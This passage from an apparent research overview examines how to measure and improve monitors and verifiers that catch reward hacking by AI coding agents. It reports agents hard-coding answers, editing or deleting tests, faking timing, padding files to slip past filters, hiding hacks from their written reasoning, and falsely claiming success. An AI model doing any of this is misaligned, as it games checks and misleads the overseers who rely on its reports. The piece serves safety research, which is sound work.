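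A developer can also look for exploits without asking a model to read the whole transcript. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues compared three cheaper methods on 154 programming problems: hidden tests, an edit detector and AI judges. They held back up to ten tests per problem and showed the judges only the problem and the final program.

Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The other three used heuristics, such as solving small inputs properly and printing a fixed answer for large ones. Some bad programs also passed the hidden tests, including three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions. Some hacks weren't counted in this comparison because the agent had hard-coded only a few answers and still failed the visible tests.

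Only Gemini CLI set off the check for edited files, and it did so six times. In five cases it had deleted the test program after passing, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth it had edited the test program and removed the time limit, which Gabor and colleagues counted as a hack even though the submitted solution was correct. This kind of check can't detect hard-coded answers, which made up all the other hacks.

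The AI judges did better. Among 308 submissions with 12 confirmed hacks, GPT-5 missed two and raised three false alarms. Both misses were on problems with faulty tests, but the sound problems had only about four hacks. Apart from spot checks, people reviewed only submissions that an automatic method had flagged, so the 12 would not include a hack that every method missed.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, used a different kind of evidence, the numbers a language model computes for each word or word fragment as it writes. They trained simple classifiers to recognise cheating from these numbers while the agent, Qwen3-8B, was solving competition problems. Combined with features of the finished files, such as deleted test cases, the classifiers caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and each check took about 8 milliseconds.

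In those runs, the agent had instructions to pass the tests "by any means necessary". With a neutral prompt and tests that it couldn't edit, the agent took shortcuts in only 37 of 4,000 runs. Jiang and colleagues applied six detectors, not including the combined monitor, to these runs without retraining. The detectors caught between 70% and 87% of the shortcuts. Two of the six work by asking the model whether it answered truthfully and then reading its internal state. These two had caught 91% to 93% in the main test but caught 70% and 78% here. They also flagged less than 0.5% of honest runs, so part of the drop may come from a threshold that was stricter than intended.

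### Why people disagree about the labels

All of these figures depend on what someone decided to count as an exploit. In one task from METR's June 2025 report, an agent had to build a system for solving programming-contest problems. It often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, but none were stored. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the habit might have come from hacks that were rewarded in training, but it acknowledged that looking for answers that don't exist may not be cheating.

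Luo and colleagues count a bypass only if it affected the grade, so their definition would exclude these runs. Flagging them would raise a monitor's recall under METR's labels but would count as false alarms under Luo and colleagues' narrower definition.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much it matters whether runs are labelled for attempting a shortcut or for succeeding, which meant passing the visible tests while failing hidden ones. They labelled each run both ways. Among the test runs where the agent could edit the tests, there were 2,478 attempts and 333 successes. Detectors trained on attempts distinguished them from honest runs on the same problem with AUROCs of about 0.95 or more. Detectors trained on successes had AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65 for the same attempts. A value below 0.5 means that the detector usually gave honest runs higher suspicion scores than attempted cheating.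 The first round of labelling had skipped many failed or very short attempts, and judging them later added 8,413 exploits, about a third more than before.

Faulty tasks create another kind of dispute. One EvilGenie problem asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions, but for the input 1 the test accepts only the pair (20250126, 1). A program that solves the problem as stated would produce that pair only by luck, so an agent has to hard-code it to pass. Gabor and colleagues label this a hack but acknowledge that it could reasonably count as harmless, since the rest of the program may solve the problem correctly.

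The most common difficulty is probably telling an exploit from an honest failure. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) defines the difference exactly for one small task. An agent checks orders against delivery records and sees a score, which is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without checking them. Kezendirane wrote three example runs that all score 100% with only half the orders correct. In the two runs with cheating, restoring the removed orders or clearing the unsupported marks lowers the score to 50%. Neither repair changes the score of the honest failure, where the agent checked the orders but made mistakes.

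Monitors then judged 60 runs by a small Llama agent, including 14 attempted exploits and 35 honest failures. With one prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama monitor caught 13 of the exploits but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. With another prompt, it caught 4 exploits and flagged no honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the second prompt and the same evidence, caught 9 and flagged 1. Two fixed rules caught all 14 and flagged 1, but catching every exploit was almost certain because Kezendirane had used the same conditions to define the exploits.

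The rules and prompts did not mention a third exploit, in which the agent could pad its list with orders from outside the task and complete those to raise the share marked complete. Gemini usually described this correctly but flagged none of 25 padded runs, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. The Llama monitor flagged all 25. When it read only the plain log, it flagged none of 25 similar honest failures, but each of its explanations for the padded runs in that test incorrectly said the agent had removed required orders. Recall alone therefore does not show whether a monitor correctly describes an action it fails to flag, or flags an action for a false reason.

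### Reporting recall by class and source

On the order task, Gemini caught 9 of 14 cases of the two known exploits and none of the 25 cases of padding. Pooling these results gives 9 of 39, or 23%, which doesn't describe its performance on either group. Averaging differently doesn't fully solve this problem. When Quan and colleagues gave each dataset equal weight, Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.943, which still hides its weaker result on TRACE.

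A useful report would include a table with the number of exploits and the number caught for each exploit class within each source. For RH-Detect, such a table would clearly show that environment exploitation has no examples outside the two hardest datasets. The counts also show how uncertain each percentage is. Kezendirane gives a 95% interval of 39% to 84% for the 9 catches out of 14, and 0% to 13% for the 0 out of 25. Even a monitor that catches all 20 exploits in a class could have a true recall of only 84%.

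Each source also needs its own false-alarm rate, measured at the same threshold for all sources. Transcripts in real use aren't labelled by which dataset they resemble, so choosing the best threshold separately for each source would hide failures like GPT-5 Nano's. The report should also state whether failed attempts count as exploits, how the labelled exploits were found and whether the monitor could read the agent's reasoning, since each can change recall as much as switching monitors.

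When recall is reported this way, a developer can replace the benchmark's mix of exploits with the mix a particular model produces to calculate a pooled figure for that model. That figure is only as accurate as the estimate of the model's mix, and it leaves out any class of exploit that has no row.

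## Tracking a monitor's recall during training and use

During training, a model's mix of exploits changes from week to week, and what it writes about them can change too. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning of models that hacked programming tasks during training, and Rogero reproduces three of them. One model planned to make a verification function return true every time. Another, which ended with "Let's hack," worked out that the tests only called the main function and checked its return value, so it decided to report success whenever the input was empty.

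A monitor that reads this reasoning can look for the plan. Without it, recall in Bercovich and colleagues' test fell from 82% to 44%.

Rogero, citing the OpenAI work, warns that building the monitor into the training signal, for example by lowering the reward whenever it finds a plan to cheat, can teach models to obscure their reasoning and keep hacking. A recall figure measured before such training would be out of date by the end of it, even if nobody had changed the monitor.

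### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google produced a similar effect by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

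Suppose a monitor catches exactly the hacks that the model mentions, and suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the telltale features. For every 100 hacks at the start, the figures would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Monitor's recall | 89% | 64% |

A developer who counted only the monitor's flags would conclude that hacking had fallen by a tenth, when it had risen by a quarter. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from only two runs.

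Google and OpenAI now try to keep their monitors out of the reward. According to a policy thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Instead, it uses what they find to harden its training environments. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI issued in September 2026. They say that graders should penalize exploits, but automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, and that a separate live monitor with high recall should look for misaligned actions. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, when a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged.

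The drawback is that an exploit the grader accepts keeps earning reward after the monitor catches it, until somebody repairs the grader or the environment. But training no longer favors exploits the monitor misses over ones it catches, which is the effect that reduced recall from 80% to 10% in the invented example at the start.

Recall can still drift for other reasons. Repairs to the environment change which exploits work, and a new model may show less in its reasoning than the last one. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports the company's claim that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what appears in their reasoning. Recall may drift on only some tasks. In two earlier training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1, monitors could on average detect misbehavior about as well at the end as at the start, but detection got worse on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning.

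Recall can also rise during training. EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, then searched the reasoning behind its later exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), the reasoning behind 35 of 56 exploits contained no such words. At a later checkpoint, this was true of only 32 of 192. The early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. A monitor that searched for stated intent would have missed most of them and caught most of the later ones. Developers therefore have to measure recall again, because they can't correct an old figure by assuming a steady decline.

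### Estimating recall from a random sample

The number of exploits a monitor catches is easy to find, because people can check its flags. The number it misses has to come from work it did not flag, and the proof that a verifier's own record cannot reveal its errors explains why only an outside judgement will do. In each period, say a week, the developer audits the flagged transcripts, or a sample of them, and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If $C$ is the number of confirmed exploits among the flagged transcripts, $U$ the number of unflagged transcripts, $n$ the number of those that auditors read and $k$ the number of exploits they find there, then

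$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{C}{C + U\,k/n} .$$

In a hypothetical week, the monitor flags 2,000 of 100,000 transcripts, and audits confirm 90% of the flags, so it has caught 1,800 exploits. Auditors then read 500 of the 98,000 unflagged transcripts and find one exploit. Each sampled transcript represents 196 unflagged transcripts, so the auditors estimate that the monitor missed 196 exploits. Its estimated recall is therefore 1,800 / 1,996, or about 90%.

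That recall estimate depends on a single discovered exploit. If auditors find one exploit in 500 unflagged transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The monitor would then have missed between about 5 and 1,090 exploits, for a 95% range for recall of roughly 62% to 99.7%. Uncertainty about the flagged transcripts matters much less. If auditors had checked only 200 of the 2,000 flags and confirmed 180, the number of caught exploits could be between about 1,700 and 1,880, which moves the central estimate of recall by less than one point.

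If the auditors find no exploits, the formula gives a recall of 100%, which is far more than the sample can support. When a share $u$ of the unflagged transcripts are exploits, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is $(1-u)^n$. That chance drops to 5% when $u$ is about $3/n$, so statisticians use $3/n$ as an upper limit on $u$, known as the rule of three. For a sample of 500, the limit is 0.6%, or 588 missed exploits, which means recall is probably at least 75%. Supporting a claim of at least 95% would take about 3,100 audits that find nothing, and 99% would take about 16,000.

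| Unflagged transcripts audited | Exploits found | Estimated recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 100% | at least 75% |
| 500 | 1 | 90% | 62% to 99.7% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 90% | 83% to 95% |

Small samples can reveal a collapse in recall but not a gradual decline. Suppose the model produces 2,000 exploits every week. If recall falls from 90% to 80%, the number of missed exploits doubles from 200 to 400, but a sample of 500 will contain an average of two missed exploits instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If recall falls to 10%, the sample will contain about nine, which would be hard to overlook.

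Combining ten weekly samples gives the precision of 5,000 audits, but the result averages over ten weeks in which the model kept changing. That average may be out of date, so a developer who wants a current figure has to accept less precision or run more audits.

If the monitor gives scores, auditors can sample more heavily from the transcripts just below its threshold, where missed exploits may be concentrated. For example, they might read 250 of the 8,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts and 250 of the other 90,000. Each exploit found in the first group then counts as 32 in the estimate, and each one found in the second counts as 360. The estimate remains correct on average, and it becomes more precise if most of the missed exploits are in the first group. Auditors still have to sample low-scoring transcripts, since the MALT run in which an agent slowed down the clock received a suspicion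 score of 0.

The estimate also covers only transcripts that reach the monitor. METR and the research group Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on July 21, 2026. Diario TI reports that they found about 10% of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor from its programming tool Codex may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If a tenth of the transcripts in the invented week had bypassed the monitor and contained exploits at the same rate as the others, a recall of 90% on the monitored transcripts would mean 81% overall.

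### When the auditors make mistakes

All of this assumes that auditors recognise every exploit they read. If they overlook the same share in flagged and unflagged work, the errors cancel out because caught and missed exploits are undercounted by the same proportion. But auditors probably do better on flagged work, where the monitor's output shows them what to look for. Suppose they recognise every flagged exploit but only half of the unflagged ones. The one unflagged exploit they found in the invented week then represents 392 missed exploits instead of 196, and recall is 82% rather than 90%.

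Worse, auditors may be unable to recognize the same class of exploits as the monitor. They would then find none of those exploits however many transcripts they read, and reading more would only make a wrong estimate of the monitor's recall look more certain. This is a real danger when the auditor is an AI model similar to the monitor, since the two large models in Zhang's experiment struggled with each other's errors as much as with their own.

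The opposite error can also ruin the estimate. If auditors wrongly call one honest transcript in 500 an exploit, they will on average find one "missed exploit" in the weekly sample even when the monitor has missed none. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% would be excellent for most purposes, but here it could account for every missed exploit the audit reports. Every exploit found in unflagged work therefore deserves a second, more careful review. In Zhang's audit, such a review removed about a third of the solutions first marked wrong.

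Developers can measure how many exploits their auditors miss by adding known exploits to the unflagged transcripts the auditors review. If auditors find 10 of 20 planted exploits, they catch about half, so the developer can double its estimate of how many exploits the monitor missed. This correction is rough with only 20 planted exploits, because the 95% confidence interval for the share auditors catch runs from about 27% to 73%.

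### Planting exploits at a steady rate

The developer can also test the monitor with seeded exploits, by mixing, say, 50 transcripts with known exploits into the ordinary flow each week and counting how many the monitor flags. These transcripts must stay out of the training data, so that the model doesn't learn from them, and out of the counts used in the random-sample estimate.

If the monitor flags 45 of the 50 planted transcripts, its recall on them is 90%, with a 95% range of about 78% to 97%. This range is much narrower than the one from 500 random audits because every planted transcript contains an exploit, and the random sample contained only one. A drop to 30 the next week would be too large to blame on chance. Seeding also needs no auditors, since the developer already knows which transcripts contain exploits, and it can measure recall separately for each exploit class.

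Its weakness is that it measures recall only on the exploits that somebody chose to plant. Even when the classes of exploit are right, the examples can become outdated. If Google's developers had collected seeded exploits at the start of the run with the accidental penalty, the model would have mentioned its hack in 89% of them. A monitor that relied on such mentions would have kept scoring 89% on those examples while its recall on the model's new hacks fell to 64%. Developers can reduce this problem by replacing old examples with exploits from the current model, including ones that random audits found after the monitor missed them.

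Seeding and random audits fail in different ways, so it is useful to compare their results. If recall on seeded exploits stays at 90% while auditors keep finding exploits the monitor missed, the seeded exploits no longer resemble what the model does. Estimating how many classes of exploit nobody has found yet requires a different method.

### Looking for exploits before they become common

Some exploits are so rare early in training that neither the monitor nor an auditor is likely to see one. EleutherAI tried to estimate their frequency with importance sampling, which samples rare events more often than they would normally occur and then adjusts the estimate to account for this.

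A reasoning model usually begins an exploit by thinking about how to exploit the task, so the researchers write the first few words of that reasoning and let the model continue. Suppose the model would choose a particular opening once in a million attempts, and half of its continuations from there are exploits. Ordinary sampling would take about two million attempts to produce one such exploit. If the researchers instead draw openings from a separate source that supplies this one 1% of the time, 1,000 attempts will include it about ten times and produce about five exploits. To correct for the opening being more common, they multiply each exploit by the opening's natural probability divided by its probability under the source, which is one ten-thousandth. Dividing the total by 1,000 attempts gives the correct rate of one in two million.

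In general, if $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model itself would write opening $y_i$, $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the source supplies it, and $E_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $m$ attempts is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)} .$$

The method needs openings that lead to exploits but still sound like the model. EleutherAI got them by training a second copy of the model on exploits with the reasoning left out. When this copy was allowed to reason again, about 34% of its attempts were successful exploits, and its reasoning was generally explicit about the intention to exploit. Because the reasoning had not been trained directly, it stayed fairly close to what the original model would write. With five-word openings from the copy, the model at its first checkpoint produced exploits in 4.1% of attempts, compared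 with 0.5% with openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

EleutherAI used programming problems from its djinn collection and measured the true exploit rates by running the model many times without any opening supplied. The estimates were poor early on:

| Training checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
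| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the early checkpoints, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. The formula is correct on average only if the source sometimes supplies every opening that can lead to an exploit. It rarely supplied the most likely ones, because most early exploits followed from reasoning that didn't mention cheating. The estimates above 100% show how noisy the method is, since a few attempts with very large weights can dominate the sum.

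The trend in the early estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope of these estimates to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of attempts. After two or three checkpoints, the slope perfectly separated the six cases that did from the ten that did not (AUROC 1.00). Openings from Claude gave an AUROC of 0.52, about the same as guessing. But eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the test mostly involved distinguishing those models from the one that had. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is much easier than predicting what a single reinforcement learning run will do.

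Importance sampling estimates how often the model will use a listed exploit, not how often the monitor will catch it. If the estimate for an exploit rises, a developer could plant more examples of it before it becomes common. But the attempts this method generates would be misleading tests for a monitor that reads reasoning, because their reasoning discusses the exploit from the first words, unlike the reasoning in most early exploits that arose naturally.

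### What laboratories report doing

OpenAI is known to do part of this tracking continuously. Its monitoring system first runs classifiers that need little compute on the model's internal activity, then sends anything suspicious to an AI reviewer, which reads the agent's reasoning and actions. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity the classifiers do not flag. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the classifiers detect unknown forms of misalignment.

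In the invented week, 5% of the unflagged work would be 4,900 transcripts, enough for a fairly precise estimate of the classifiers' recall. But the AI reviewer does the auditing, so anything it also misses goes uncounted. Reward hacking matters most in reinforcement learning runs of OpenAI's most advanced models, but those runs skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer, so the 5% sample provides no information about recall in them.

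Developers also need to audit the monitor itself. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the company's methods for evaluating its monitors. Diario TI adds synthetic transcripts and notes that the company gave no detection rates. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two sibling models, partly because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol. A developer who replaces the model behind a monitor therefore needs to measure recall again, even if the exploits haven't changed.

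Like seeding, these tests use known cases, but the accounts of them do not describe planting exploits continuously in live traffic. Importance sampling for rare hacks is at an earlier stage. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from finished examples, and says the method still needs testing in reinforcement learning runs.

OpenAI also tracks the number of misalignment flags across training steps and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run, according to *How we measure alignment*. The trend depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how much of the misbehavior the monitors catch, and Google's run shows that these can move in opposite directions. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions, which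 could help show whether a change in flags comes from the model's behavior or the monitors' recall.

Recall is harder to measure once customers use a model, because the tasks and exploits differ from those in training. Rogero describes a study in which the research organization Transluce searched real programming sessions for cases where agents lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. A monitor's recall on altered tests is weak evidence of its recall on false reports of success.

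Privacy also limits audits, because somebody would have to read customers' unflagged work. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's external monitoring does not routinely send even flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. A partial substitute is to have successive models continue the same set of de-identified conversations, as OpenAI does. Using the same conversations keeps a change in customers' tasks from being mistaken for a change in the model. However, a model may behave differently if it notices that the tool responses are simulated.

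### Training with a monitor that misses some exploits

A developer who lets a monitor affect training needs to know how much recall is enough. One experiment tested this by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The model could cheat by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. Before training, it did so or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. Without a monitor, it learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it was hacking 79% of the time.

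The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor. The penalty method subtracted as much reward from a flagged attempt as a correct solution earned, while screening removed flagged attempts from the training data. With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both models also programmed better than one trained without the loophole. Screening was slightly less effective because the model kept overwriting the test function in otherwise correct attempts, and screening didn't penalize this.

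The researchers then made the monitor worse by reversing some of its verdicts at random, so that it was right 90% or 70% of the time. Penalties still reduced hacking more than screening did, but they also did more damage to the model's programming ability. A simple calculation shows why. Let a pass earn 1 point and a flag cost 1 point. The average rewards are then:

| Attempt | Perfect monitor | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
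|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Exploit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Honest failure | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

With a perfect monitor, an exploit earns no more than an honest failure. With a monitor that is 70% accurate, an exploit earns 0.6 points more than an honest failure, so training still rewards cheating on problems the model can't solve. The advantage of an honest solution over an exploit also shrinks from 1 point to 0.4.

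A larger penalty can make up for random errors. If $r$ is the monitor's recall, $f$ its false-alarm rate and $\lambda$ the penalty, the average reward is $1 - r\lambda$ for an exploit and $-f\lambda$ for an honest failure. The exploit's average reward is no longer higher once $\lambda$ reaches $1/(r-f)$, which is 1.25 for the 90% monitor and 2.5 for the 70% monitor.

But real monitors may catch nearly every exploit in one class and none in another. An exploit in a class the monitor never flags earns the full point, while an honest solution earns $1 - f\lambda$ on average because of false alarms. With a false-alarm rate $f$ of 30% and a penalty $\lambda$ of 2.5, that is only 0.25. Raising the penalty to suppress exploits the monitor sometimes catches therefore makes honest work even less rewarding than the exploits it never catches. A developer who knows only the recall pooled across classes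 can't tell whether a higher penalty will help or do harm.

The experiment with Qwen3-4B offers some evidence that the pattern of a monitor's errors matters more than their number. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was only 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it kept hacking at 0%. Hacking averaged 15% with the monitor artificially degraded to 90% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of hacking. The comparison is suggestive at best, because each method was run only three times and the 90% monitor was judged a failure because of one run.

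Another monitor in the experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a judge, identified hacks with 67% accuracy on examples set aside beforehand but only about 50% during training. The researchers also sometimes saw the model learn to exploit flaws in a monitor.

### Making missed exploits less harmful

Missed exploits can affect a model's behavior beyond the task at hand. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero's summary of the work, later training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Penalizing hacks with a perfect monitor reduced the spread to other behavior, but no developer has a perfect monitor for a real training run.

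Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that then hacks is following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for defying them. Developers hope that when they later remove the permission, the model will stop hacking and won't have learned to misbehave in other ways.

Telling the model during training that it may hack depends less on a monitor's recall than penalizing hacks does. A penalty works only on the exploits that the monitor flags, whereas the instruction accompanies every attempt and so also covers exploits that nobody has noticed. It does not stop the model from hacking during training, though, so the pass rate remains inflated and developers still have to find the loopholes if they want the model to learn the task.

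In the Qwen3-4B experiment, inoculation gave only modest protection. When the researchers removed the permission after training, results varied widely between runs and programming ability suffered. They also tried instructions that described the specific loophole, but this made the method much less general, since developers can describe only a loophole they already know about. Rogero notes that other researchers have found gaps in inoculation prompting, that nobody understands well why it works, and that Anthropic recommends it only as one defense among several.

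## Attacking and repairing verifiers in a loop

Developers can search for loopholes before training starts by telling an AI model to cheat the verifier and then repairing the flaws it finds. By contrast, a monitor can flag an exploit only after a model has used it, and telling a model that it may hack does not close any loopholes. Developers usually measure their progress by the *attack success rate*, the share of deliberate attempts to cheat a verifier that succeed.

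This rate depends on both how often the attacker finds an exploit and what share of those exploits the verifier misses, so a low rate can reflect a strong verifier or a weak attacker.

### How many tasks an attacker can cheat

Terminal-agent benchmarks give an AI agent a command line and a job, such as configuring a server, and a test script checks the result. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to attack 1,968 tasks from five such benchmarks. They gave each model the task but not the test script, and told it to pass without doing the work. Models sometimes did the job anyway, so an AI judge separated exploits from honest solutions and classed a quarter of the 4,848 passing attempts as honest. The audit found 323 hackable tasks, or 16%.

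*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 3,632 successful hacks but counts 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. The totals differ because 108 tasks appear in two of the benchmarks, and the larger total counts them twice. Bercovich and colleagues list these tasks in their description of how the team collected the Terminal Wrench dataset.

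None of the three papers explains why the number of hackable tasks rose. Both counts include 238 tasks from SETA, the largest of the five benchmarks, so the increase came entirely from the other four, where the count rose from 85 to 171. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it rose from 13 to 47 of the 89 tasks. The new total of 409 exceeds the 395 candidates that Bercovich and colleagues selected after more than 40,000 trial attacks. Further attacks confirmed that 331 of those candidates were hackable, and this figure is the easiest to check because the dataset includes the recorded attacks.

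The most common exploit was a program that passed the tests but did no real work. One agent, asked to diagnose failing disks from their technical data, ignored the data and took its answers from file names such as "failing_hdd". Many tasks had several unrelated flaws, so repairing one would leave the others. In a task that required setting up a virtual display, attackers passed by installing empty packages, running a fake process or replacing the program that reports the screen's resolution.

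How many exploits an audit finds depends heavily on the attacker. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had AI models write wrong repairs for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A repair counted as an exploit if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' repair when a script ran both on the same inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4% of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs, which together found exploits for 35 of the 49 tasks (71%). Both models had seen the first 30 lines of the developers' repair. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's average fell to 32.0%.

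Running both repairs was necessary because, when Sonnet 5.5 hadn't seen the developers' repair, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that same repair. But a difference in behavior doesn't prove that a repair is wrong, since a bug can have more than one good fix. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes lowers the 57.8% to 21.8%.

### Exploits that work on a whole benchmark

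While these audits looked for flaws in individual tasks, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for flaws in the software that grades every task in a benchmark. Its tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to first map how the benchmark assigns scores and where the grader relies on anything the tested agent can influence. The coding agent then checks for eight classes of flaw, such as answers stored where the tested agent can reach them. Finally, it writes an exploit, which must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a tested agent.

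BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a short file added to the project changed every test result to a pass. On Terminal-Bench, BenchJack could read the grading code and look for a flaw that all the tasks shared, and one exploit passed all 241 tasks. Bercovich and colleagues found that attackers who saw only the task descriptions had hacked about 15% of that benchmark's tasks.

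A second coding agent then repaired each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. The share was still 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 95% on Terminal-Bench. On SkillsBench, the repair deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the next exploit padded its files with comments to exceed that size.

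Wang and colleagues found that repairs held best when the grader read data that the agent couldn't tamper with, produced by a different user account, process or container (an isolated virtual computer). If the agent controls the computer on which the tests run, it can replace the programs that any new check uses. The repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro interprets test output outside the agent's container, and BenchJack could hack only 23% of its tasks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10% on each of the four better-designed benchmarks, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld.

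BenchJack measures which exploits a benchmark permits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that models use these exploits in ordinary evaluations, and that some might be hard for a model to create.

### How the hacker-fixer loop works

Zhong and colleagues turned attack and repair into an automatic process with three AI agents. One of their test cases is KernelBench, where an agent writes a program for a graphics processor. The program has to give the same results as a reference program, and its score is the reference program's running time divided by its own. A known exploit replaces the clock function so that the measured time is zero. Each round of the loop has three steps:

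1. **Attack.** The hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It has up to three attempts, and later attempts can draw on summaries of the earlier failures.
2. **Repair.** The fixer reads the record of the successful attack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it.
3. **Check.** The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited verifier. If it passes, the edit becomes permanent. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

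In the next round, the hacker attacks the repaired verifier. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. Without the solver, the fixer could block every attack by making the verifier reject everything.

Two additions help the loop find and repair more flaws. The fixers for different tasks share repairs that apply to all of them, and the hacker can read the verifier's source code. On a KernelBench task about averaging three-dimensional data, a hacker with the source noticed that it could also raise its score by slowing the reference program. It found that program in memory and made it do pointless extra work, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Hackers with the source used this kind of exploit twice, while hackers without the source never used it in 49 attempts.

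Zhong and colleagues point out that an attacker could in principle get this idea from the scoring formula alone. By the rule of three, an audit that finds no successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so a training run with thousands of attempts could still contain the exploit many times.

### What the first loop achieved

The hacker and the fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, and the final tests used stronger attackers that could not read the verifier. For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues collected 15 exploit strategies from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro make 133 attempts to carry them out. The success rate of these attacks fell from 62% to 0% after eight rounds. For attacks without hints, it fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

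However, the final verifier behind the fall from 62% to 0% also rejected every honest solution. To save money, the KernelBench experiment used a fixed reference program as the solver. The task instructions recommend a standard way to load custom code, but the reference program never uses it, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that method along with the exploits. The researchers then stepped in manually, showing the fixer an honest solution that had failed and asking for the smallest change that would let it pass. With that change, the verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's, and still blocked every attack in the test.

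The attackers also had no chance to adapt, because the researchers collected one set of attacks and scored it against each version of the verifier. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes no difference for attackers that get neither the source code nor any feedback. But a model in reinforcement learning gets feedback through its reward.

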